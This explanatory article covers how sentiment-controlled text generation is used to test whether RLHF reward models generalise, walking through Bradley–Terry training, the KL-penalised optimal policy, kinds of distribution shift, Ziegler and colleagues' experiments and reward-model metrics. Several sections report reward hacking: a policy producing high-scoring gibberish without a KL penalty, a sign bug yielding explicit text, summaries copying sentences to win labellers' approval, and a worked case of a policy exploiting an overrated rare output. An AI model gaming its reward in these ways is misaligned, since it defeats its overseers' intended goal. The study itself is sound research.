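# Testing whether reward models generalise with sentiment-controlled text generation

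## What is a sentiment-controlled generation task, and why use one to study reward models?

Sentiment-controlled text generation is a task in which a language model must continue a text from its opening so that the whole text expresses a chosen sentiment, nearly always a positive one. The opening may come from a film review, a product review or a novel.

Sentiment-controlled generation has few practical uses, and researchers mostly use it as a small-scale version of how companies train chatbots. In both cases one model, the *policy*, writes text and another, the *reward model*, scores it, and training then makes high-scoring text more likely. The reward model learns what counts as good from a limited set of examples, so the result of training depends heavily on whether its scores stay accurate on texts unlike those examples. This is hard to check for a chatbot, because "good" means whatever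 people would prefer, and researchers have to ask them. For sentiment, a classifier (a program that estimates how favourable a text is) can stand in for those people and score any text.

The task in its present form goes back to OpenAI experiments described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In one prompt, a short piece of fiction, Pearl and her companions walk into a police station where a senior constable is studying some papers. Before reward training, the language model continued with "Hello, I'm Pearl and this is my friend, Mike". After training for positive sentiment, it had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". Both continuations fit the scene, but the second is happier. Most later work uses film reviews instead. In *PITA* (2025), the model is given the first 60 tokens of a review (a token is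 a word or a piece of one) and has to make the finished review as positive as it can. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) uses the task as one of three tests of a new alignment method.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the core of RLHF as optimising a stand-in for human preferences while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases.

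The first phase is supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers further train a pretrained language model to imitate ordinary text of the relevant kind, such as film reviews. The resulting model, called the *reference policy*, writes plausible positive and negative reviews in roughly the proportions found in its training data.

The next step is to collect data for the reward model. The reference policy writes two continuations of the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one, which gives a *preference pair*. The judge is a person in ordinary RLHF and the classifier in the sentiment task. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in synthetic tests.

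To get from comparisons to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward for continuation y of prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better continuation a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

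loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the preferred continuation 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 when it scores the preferred continuation 3 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change it, and a reward of zero has no meaning on its own.

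Bradley–Terry describes a judge who sometimes picks the worse text, more often when the two are close in quality. Unlike a human judge, the classifier in most of these experiments always picks the continuation it scores higher. A reward model that already ranks every pair correctly can then keep lowering its loss by spreading its scores further apart, so the order of its scores is much more informative than their size. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) avoids this by adding random Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores before picking a winner. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has exactly the distribution that Bradley–Terry assumes.

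The final phase trains the policy. It starts as a copy of the reference policy and changes so as to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence measures, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. In practice, the training program subtracts β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) from the reward of each continuation y, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates y after x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own output, this penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

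Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety, and it keeps the policy to texts that the reward model can score meaningfully. In the sentiment task it also defines part of the goal. The reward measures only how happy the text is, not whether it is coherent or relevant, so without the penalty the policy would drift into cheerful but incoherent text. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model of ordinary prose, so the continuation still has Pearl in the police station.

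Two training algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples continuations from the policy, scores them, and makes those that score better than expected more likely, while keeping each change to the policy small. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, both relative to the reference policy.

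### The best possible policy, worked by hand

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus β times KL is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all continuations and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof that Rafailov and colleagues give is short. Substitute this definition into the objective and it becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no influence on the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is to set π equal to π_opt.

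Suppose Pearl's scene had only three possible continuations. The constable snaps at the visitors (reward −1), asks for their names (reward 0), or greets them warmly (reward 2). The reference policy writes these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.10.

When β = 2, the factors exp(r/β) are 0.607, 1 and 2.718. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.303, 0.300 and 0.544. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.147, gives the new probabilities. The same steps with β = 1 give the last column.

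| | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constable snaps | −1 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.094 |
| Constable asks names | 0 | 0.300 | 0.262 | 0.153 |
| Constable greets warmly | 2 | 0.200 | 0.474 | 0.753 |
| Average reward | | −0.10 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Reward rises fastest at first, by 0.78 points over the first 0.20 nats of KL and by another 0.73 over the next 0.53 nats. A policy that always wrote the warm greeting would get the full 2 points, but its KL would be 1.61. With β = 1, its reward minus penalty would be 0.39, compared with 0.67 for the policy in the last column. The formula also only reweights continuations that the reference policy already writes, so a continuation with zero probability under that policy stays at zero, however large its reward.

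Nobody can fill in such a table for real text. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about 10^113 possible texts. That is too many to sum over to compute Z(x), so they had to approach the optimum step by step with PPO. For small KL values, they could estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β).

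DPO avoids computing Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a preference pair share the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. Readers can check this with the last column of the table. The log-ratio is log(0.753 / 0.2) = 1.33 for the warm greeting and log(0.094 / 0.5) = −1.67 for the snapping constable. These differ by 3, as do their rewards. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which researchers can test like any other.

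### Three shifts behind one word

Researchers may use quite different tests to check whether a reward model "generalises", and a good result on one is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

In *prompt shift*, the prompts come from a new domain. For example, a reward model trained on book reviews might have to judge reviews of kitchen products. The goal is the same, and the same model may write the continuations, but the vocabulary and the qualities worth praising differ. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) isolates this shift by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators.

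Training causes *policy shift* even when the domain stays the same. The reward model was trained on texts from the reference policy, and as the policy improves, its texts resemble those less. In the three-continuation example, the warm greeting makes up a fifth of what the reference policy writes and three quarters of what the best policy at β = 1 writes. Suppose the reward model overrates that greeting by half a point and scores the other two continuations correctly. Its scores are then too high by an average of 0.10 on the reference policy's texts and 0.38 on the best policy's.

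Collecting more preference pairs from the reference policy may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited pairs, training can settle on the wrong reward model for a later policy. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, which is realistic. The model must then be wrong somewhere, and training puts the errors on text that the reference policy rarely writes. The paper's solution keeps the same pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write.

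*Goal shift* is a change in what the judge wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) creates one using film reviews and two simulated groups. The majority values only brevity, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The two groups may well choose differently between the same two continuations, so a reward model that learned the majority's preferences perfectly would still misjudge the minority's.

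Goal shift and prompt shift can be hard to tell apart. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early study of review classification, gives the example of "unpredictable", which is bad news about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. For a reward model that has tied the word to a low score, the effect is the same as if "positive" had changed its meaning between the two reviews. But a judge who reads the whole sentence applies the same standard to both, which is whether the reviewer liked the thing. On that reading, the goal is the same, and the reward model's training pairs didn't cover this part of it. It seems best to keep the name "goal shift" for cases like the two groups, where the same text in the same context gets a different score.

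LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how shifts in prompts and responses separately affect a reward model's accuracy. They took a reward model for English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses therefore reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts, at least for this model. Translation is a crude substitute for the shift that happens in training, though. A policy under reward pressure moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, which could well reduce accuracy more than translation does.

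There is also some theory. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the average reward that a reward model gives a policy and the average reward the policy truly earns. The gap is at most

C_prompt × C_policy × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its own training distribution).

C_policy compares the policy with the reference policy, which wrote the training texts. For a single prompt, it is the square root of the average of (π / π_ref)² over the reference policy's texts. With many prompts, it is the largest of these values. For the table above, C_policy is 1.22 when β = 2 and 1.71 when β = 1, so halving the weight on the KL penalty raises the bound on the error by 40%. C_prompt compares the prompts in use with the labelled prompts in the same way. If kitchen products made up a tenth of the labelled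 prompts and make up half of the prompts in use, with books as the rest, C_prompt is 1.67. With this shift in prompts and β = 1, the bound allows an error nearly three times the one measured in training.

These are upper bounds, and the actual error may be far lower. If kitchen reviews never appeared among the labelled prompts, C_prompt is infinite and there is no guarantee. This is true of any *held-out domain*, a kind of text whose preference labels played no part in training the reward model. The theory therefore can't show whether a reward learned on books works on kitchen products, which has to be tested by experiment. It also doesn't cover goal shift, because Tang and colleagues assume one true reward throughout.

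Experiments on real preference data tend to mix the shifts together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and tested them on others. In one case, a large model learned from a smaller model's labels on the dataset HelpSteer3. It beat the smaller model by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3's test set and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but fell 2.61 points behind it on Anthropic Helpful. The study points out that prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and annotators' standards may all differ between such datasets, so these results don't show which difference caused the failure on Anthropic Helpful.

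### What the classifier buys, and what it costs

In a sentiment experiment, the judge is a computer program, and the researcher can change either the judge or the domain while keeping the other fixed. These two features account for most of the task's appeal.

Rafailov and colleagues chose the task for a controlled evaluation because the true reward is available, which it never is for summaries or dialogue. After training, they could score the policy's output with the classifier that supplies the true reward, rather than rely on the learned reward model's scores. They could also train a second policy directly on the classifier's scores. If this second policy also does badly, the optimisation is at least partly at fault, because no learned reward model was involved.

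Human judges are less consistent than a classifier, which returns the same score for the same text every time. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices of the best of four continuations, for both sentiment and summaries, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). So when a reward model disagrees with a human judge, the model may be wrong, or the judge may have been inconsistent.

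Experiments on this task also cost very little. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set, which gave them 150,000 labelled pairs without human annotators. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* trains its reward model on just 10,000 pairs. The models are small. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, and *PITA* trains a one-billion-parameter reward model for one of its baselines. A university group can afford to repeat such runs with different random seeds and values of β, which it can rarely do with a full chatbot.

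Sentiment tasks make it easy to switch domains, because people review almost everything and shops sort the reviews by product. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses preference pairs from some domains and only plain text from the target domain, then tests the result on four held-out kinds of sentiment text. If the task relied on human preferences, people would have to annotate data in every new domain just to score the test.

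The drawback is that the "ground truth" is itself a learned model. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses a public classifier, a small DistilBERT network fine-tuned on film reviews, and reports a validation accuracy of 0.93, so the classifier mislabels about one in fourteen reviews of the kind it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues switched to a larger classifier after finding the default one's rewards "somewhat inaccurate". The 0.93 figure is also for complete reviews written by people, while in the experiments the classifier scores text written by a language model, often a fragment that stops after a few dozen tokens.

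For many purposes, the classifier's mistakes do no harm, because its score is defined as the goal and the reward model is meant to reproduce it, mistakes included. If a reward model matches the classifier on books but not on kitchen products, that is a sound finding about those two models, though a less reliable one about sentiment.

This problem is worst in experiments on new domains, which the task is supposed to make easy. If an experiment moves from film reviews to reviews of kitchen products, a classifier trained on film reviews is outside its training domain, as is the reward model, and its labels may be partly arbitrary. A reward model that recognised praise well would then score lower for disagreeing with the classifier, while one that had learned the classifier's quirks would score higher. Researchers can and should check the classifier against reviewers' star ratings in each domain,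 but those ratings exist only for text that people wrote, not for the policy's continuations.

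## What happened when a product-review classifier became the reward for writing fiction?

In the first experiment on this task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and used it outside that domain, as the reward for a language model that continued novels. They also trained a policy on human preferences and had people compare the two policies. The comparison gives an early measure of how well a sentiment reward carries over from one kind of text to another, but it is hard to interpret.

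The classifier was a Transformer (the usual neural-network design for language) with only six layers. It learned from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews to estimate the probability p that a review is positive. The reward was the log odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), which is 0 when p is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Log odds have no upper limit, so a policy can continue to increase its reward even when the classifier already rates its text as almost certainly positive.

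The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, further trained on BookCorpus, a large collection of mostly self-published novels. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy generated a 24-token continuation. The classifier scored the prompt and continuation together, so the policy produced between 27% and 43% of the tokens in each scored text.

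### A simulated labeller

Ziegler and colleagues first used a simulated labeller in place of people. It compared continuations and always chose the one with the highest classifier score, and a reward model was trained on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. Direct training needs a classifier score for every continuation the policy writes, two million in a standard run, so the reward model needed only 1% to 3% as many judgements. These runs used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a target KL of 8 nats and five random seeds.

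The experiment tested the reward model only under policy shift, and the model still worked after 8 nats of it. The result is not evidence about a change of domain, because the simulated labeller judged continuations of novels, which the policy also wrote, and the classifier's score was itself the goal.

The team also compared its policies with an estimate of the best possible one, using the reweighting formula from the previous section. After two million continuations, PPO was well below the estimated optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

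The estimate is practical only at modest KL. At 10 nats, a typical text from the best policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. Finding such texts would take tens of thousands of samples per prompt from the reference policy.

### Five thousand human choices

In the human version, workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI saw an excerpt and four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. A new reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy with a KL target of 10 nats. Runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs from the reference policy, so the training program raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% at a time.

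The team repeated the procedure for "vividly descriptive" text, with a target of 6 nats. To compare two policies, they used 1,024 excerpts and decided each one by a majority vote of three labellers. The table gives the percentage of excerpts each policy won.

| Comparison | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 human choices vs no reward training | 88 – 12 | 86 – 14 |
| 5,000 human choices vs review classifier | 77 – 23 | not tested |
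| 5,000 vs 20,000 human choices | 48 – 52 | 47 – 53 |
| Choices collected before training vs during it | 50 – 50 | 48 – 52 |

The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first sentiment result, but that is the figure for descriptiveness. The table gives 88% for sentiment, as does OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

In the human test, 5,000 choices by people were enough, while the simulated labeller had to make at least 20,000, even though it never made a mistake. The two tests had different standards. To match direct training, the first reward model had to reproduce whatever a review classifier responds to in fiction, including the classifier's quirks. The human test only required text happier than GPT-2's ordinary output. It also used a larger model.

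Sentiment may also be unusually easy to teach. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to classify it from very few labels. An independent attempt to use their released code for music and poetry went much worse. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, samples from a policy trained using about 7,400 ratings won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons.

The human choices were noisy. Two labellers who saw the same four continuations picked the same one only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time, and an author and a labeller 44%. If one continuation is the best, and a labeller who misses it picks one of the other three at random, 38% agreement means that each labeller finds the best one roughly 56% of the time, and 62% agreement means roughly 78%. Single labels of that quality are poor, but 5,000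 of them contain plenty of information if the errors are random. Random errors also pull any comparison between policies towards 50%, so the 88% may understate the real difference.

Ziegler and colleagues left out error bars for their human evaluations because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. Sampling error with 1,024 excerpts is about three points either way, but the variation between runs could be much larger. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attribute to noise. If noise can move a result 10 points from an even split, the 88% and 77% results are still well outside that range, but the differences in the last two rows of the table could easily be chance.

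Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the learning curves of both style tasks almost exactly, using a substitute for the original book data, part of which was missing. Its sentiment runs aimed for 6 nats instead of 10. This is good evidence for the training procedure, but the reproduction included no new human comparisons of the policies, so the 88% and 77% still appear to come from one training run each.

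### What the 77% measures

The review classifier was probably of some use as a reward for fiction, even though the policy trained on human choices beat the classifier-trained policy 77% of the time. The team never compared the classifier-trained policy with the policy before reward training, but the Bradley–Terry model allows a rough estimate. The human-trained policy beat the original 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.99, while 77% corresponds to a gap of 1.21. The difference, 0.78, implies that the classifier-trained policy would have beaten the original about 69% of the time. On that scale, the classifier delivered about two fifths of the improvement that human choices did. The estimate is crude because it treats each policy as having a single strength across all prompts.

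Later research on literary sentiment suggests that the classifier was plausibly much less accurate on fiction than on reviews. Bizzoni and Feldkamp (2023), in *Comparing Transformer and Dictionary-based Sentiment Models for Literary Texts*, had two readers rate all 1,923 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and compared several classifiers' scores with the average rating. A classifier trained on product reviews did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Two classifiers trained on tweets reached 0.57 and 0.59, and the two readers' own ratings correlated at 0.62. Even simple tools based on sentiment dictionaries did better than the review classifier.

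Those classifiers differed in their underlying models as well as their training data. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*. They trained models on sentences from novels, labelled by a large language model, and tested them on the same Hemingway sentences. They measured Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to give lower numbers. Their BERT-base model, a standard model for classifying text, reached 0.58, while the review classifier in the earlier study, also a BERT-base model, reached 0.28. The tweet-trained classifiers got about 0.50 in both studies, which suggests that the figures are comparable. Some of the gap may still come from the output format, since the review classifier could only give ratings from one to five stars.

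Reviewers usually state their verdict, while novelists often leave the reader to infer a mood. When Hemingway's narrator introduces an unlucky fisherman, he describes the man's scars as "old as erosions in a fishless desert" and doesn't mention despair. In *Sentiment Analysis for Literary Texts*, an extended version of the study, Bizzoni and Feldkamp found that the sentences where readers saw sentiment and the models missed it often used calmer and more concrete words. Most of the novel is also fairly neutral. Suslov and Hashimoto report that 84.1% of its human ratings fall between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, so a judge of fiction has to notice small differences.

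Some classifiers from outside fiction still work on it. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) tested a general multilingual classifier in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, and its scores correlated at 0.61 with readers' scores for the Hemingway novel. Their own method, built from literary sentences, reached 0.62. The 2019 classifier may have done poorly partly because it was small.

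The labellers also had a different goal from the classifier's, which is a bigger problem for treating the 77% as a measure of domain shift. The classifier estimates whether a reviewer liked a product. The labellers were asked to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however positive its attitude. Under these instructions, a joyful but explicit love scene should lose to a dull conversation, but the classifier had no such rule. This is goal shift in the sense of the previous section, and a classifier could classify the sentiment of fiction perfectly and still get such cases wrong.

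The classifier may have mistaken approval for happiness because it was never trained on fiction, or it may have measured approval correctly when the labellers wanted happiness. The paper prints only nine samples for each policy, and they don't show which explanation matters more. In one prompt, a character called Ailia rises calmly to face a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy's continuation includes "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it", which would fit well in a hotel review. In the continuation from the policy trained on human choices, Gunnar smiles at Ailia, his eyes "filled with contentment". Another prompt is about a local politician, and in the classifier-trained policy's continuation the speaker calls the anecdote "a great story".

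Several other differences favoured the policy trained on human choices. Its reward model was built from the 36-layer GPT-2, while the classifier had six layers, and its judges came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained it. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous" because a policy can win by exploiting the labellers' habits. They also give no separate KL figure for the classifier-trained policy. If that policy stayed closer to the reference policy, it had less room to become positive.

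The reward in the human experiment also included a fixed rule, which gave a score of −1 to any continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, whatever its content. On the human reward model's scale, −1 was one standard deviation below the average for the reference policy's text. On the classifier's scale, it would mean a 27% chance of being positive, so the same rule could have had quite a different effect there. In the music experiment, the rule made training impossible until the experimenter removed it, because the tunes were in a text notation that rarely uses full stops and every sample scored −1.

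The 77% is therefore good evidence that 5,000 labels on the right kind of text, made with the right goal in mind, can beat a ready-made classifier trained on other text. It is weak evidence about the effect of domain shift alone. A cleaner experiment would be to have the same labellers judge continuations of product reviews under the same instructions, train a reward model on their choices, and then use it for fiction. Any loss compared with a reward model trained on fiction labels could then be attributed to the domain.

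### Gibberish and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the review classifier without the KL penalty. It produced the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", for quite different prompts, including one about a man who might have been on an aircraft that exploded. The average score was about 8.0, which means the classifier assigned this text a 99.97% probability of being a positive review. A second policy, trained with a bonus for varied output instead of the penalty, reached the same score with different gibberish.

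The policy was maximising the score that the experiment defined as the goal, so no learned reward model was at fault. The classifier had learned only from real reviews, and its training had not taught it to give low scores to strings of words that no reviewer would write, which only the KL penalty had discouraged.

The other failure came from a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because reversing all of r − β log(π/π_ref) turns the penalty for leaving ordinary language into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which restored its original effect. The policy therefore maximised −r − β log(π/π_ref), so it was trained to produce the worst text that was still fluent.

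The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the prompt, because the labellers had been giving such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest that labellers should be able to halt a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The accident is also relevant to the 77%. Explicit text could only become the policy's target if the reward model gave it the lowest scores, so the instruction about explicit content had strongly shaped the learned reward. The labellers and the classifier therefore used different criteria. How much this affected the 77% depends on how often the classifier-trained policy wrote explicit text, which the paper doesn't report.

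### Why summaries were different

Ziegler and colleagues expected to need fresh labels throughout training because the policy would shift, so they built a system that kept sending new continuations to the labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. This made no visible difference for sentiment, as the even split in the table shows. Labels on the reference policy's text were enough to train a policy 10 nats away from it.

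The same paper covers summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, where fresh labels seemed to help. With 60,000 labels each, the policy with labels collected during training beat the one with labels collected beforehand on 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the introduction) and 65% of news articles. OpenAI says that collecting labels beforehand "performed poorly", which is a strong phrase for a result only 14 or 15 points from an even split, when noise may have shifted another comparison by 10. Still, fresh labels did better on both datasets, and the researchers noticed that the Reddit policy without them often wrote inaccurate summaries.

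The contrast is probably because happy text looks much the same whichever policy writes it, with plenty of smiles and thanks. A summary, however, can be fluent but false, and a reward model can detect that only by comparing it with the source. As the policy changes, it may make new kinds of factual mistakes that the old labels didn't cover.

Fresh labels didn't ensure that the reward model learned the right goal, either. The summarisation policies ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts and 84% of articles, while the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. Copied sentences are quick to check, and the researchers suspect that hurried labellers chose them for that reason. The 88% for sentiment also comes from labellers judging a policy trained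 on choices made by the same pool of labellers, but picking the happier of two sentences probably leaves less room for such a shortcut.

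## How is the quality of a reward model measured?

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and look at the result. This is slow, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm instead, so researchers usually test the reward model on its own first. They check how many pairs of texts it ranks correctly, how closely its scores follow the true reward, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model can pass all of these checks and still produce a bad policy when used for training.

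### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the text the judge preferred. Researchers measure it on pairs kept out of training. Random guessing gets 50%. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, most questions come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% on those.

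Noisy labels limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and two texts differ by 1 in true reward, even ranking them by true reward matches the label only 73% of the time. Labels from a sentiment classifier that always picks the text it scores higher have no such noise, so every mismatch is the reward model's error.

Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on texts written by the policy it would later be used to train, and another on responses from a public dataset. The first ranked 66% of the policy's pairs and 63% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 59% and 76% for the second. A benchmark built from the public dataset would favour the second model, but the policy improved less when trained with it.

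Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to test this. A reward model does well on these if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for the right answers.

### Correlation, and why raw scores can't be compared across prompts

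Correlation with the ground-truth reward accounts for the size of the gaps, but is easy to compute wrongly. Suppose a reward model adds 5 to its score for every continuation of Pearl's police-station scene. The predicted preferences stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. The best policy also stays the same, because the extra 5 multiplies every exp(r/β) and their weighted sum Z(x) by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

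Preference pairs therefore can't determine this amount, and it may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a kitchen review and 1 for a book review doesn't mean that the kitchen review is more positive. A single score also isn't a probability that a text is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that using scores that way, for example to block unsafe answers, requires a separate step that converts them into probabilities.

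Pooling texts from many prompts can make a correlation misleading. For example, if true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 between prompts and 1 between continuations of the same prompt, a reward model that uses only the prompt could reach a pooled correlation of 0.89. It would still be useless for training, because it gives every continuation of a prompt the same score. Another model might match the true reward differences within each prompt exactly, but have prompt averages that are unrelated to the true ones and also have a standard deviation of 2. Its pooled correlation would be only 0.20, yet training on it would produce the same policy as training on the true reward. This problem can arise in sentiment experiments when the classifier scores the prompt and continuation together, as in the fiction experiment, because a cheerful prompt raises the scores of all its continuations. Subtracting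 each prompt's average from both sets of scores before computing the correlation fixes this.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its preferred text wins. Among the pairs where it gives one text an 80% chance of winning, that text should win 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines by sorting the predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed win rates in each bin, weighted by the bin's number of pairs.

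Calibration makes sense only if the scores are meant to be used in a Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) excluded two reward models from its comparison because their training method gave the scores a different meaning.

Halving all of a model's scores changes its calibration but not its accuracy. It has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. Calibration therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, which researchers can compensate for afterwards by choosing a different β.

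### A reward model that is right 96% of the time

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, A, B and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but greatly overrates C, which is rare and bad. The last two rows of the table give the best policies at β = 1, computed with the formula from the first section.

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 | |
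| Reward model's score | 0 | 1 | 8 | |
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Best policy for the reward model | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.942 | −1.84 |

If researchers sample pairs of texts from the reference policy and discard those with two identical texts, 96% of the remaining pairs contain A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. It misranks every pair that includes C. The policy trained on its scores writes C 94% of the time, and the true reward falls from 0.48 to −1.84. The reward model ranks about 1% of pairs correctly when they are sampled in the same way from this new policy.

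Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the expected calibration error is only 0.036, because the predictions for A against B are exactly right. Ordinary correlation does reveal the problem here. It is only 0.12 under the reference policy, because one huge error has a large effect on it. But if C is rarer, correlation doesn't reveal the problem either.

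| Reference probability of C | Score for C | Accuracy | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Share of C in the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 96% | 0.12 | 1.00 | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 99.96% | 0.96 | 0.14 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17 | 99.9996% | 0.999 | 0.019 | 93% |

As C becomes rarer, the score at which it dominates the trained policy's output grows only logarithmically, while its weight in an average over the reference policy's texts falls in proportion to its probability. A reward model can therefore have an arbitrarily small average error on those texts and still train a terrible policy.

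### When a small error guarantees a good policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a reward model can have a small error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best one available. In the three-text example, a small error can cause a large regret even with a KL penalty, but only if the reference policy rarely writes some bad text, the reward model overrates that text by a lot compared with β, and training gets close to the best policy for the learned scores.

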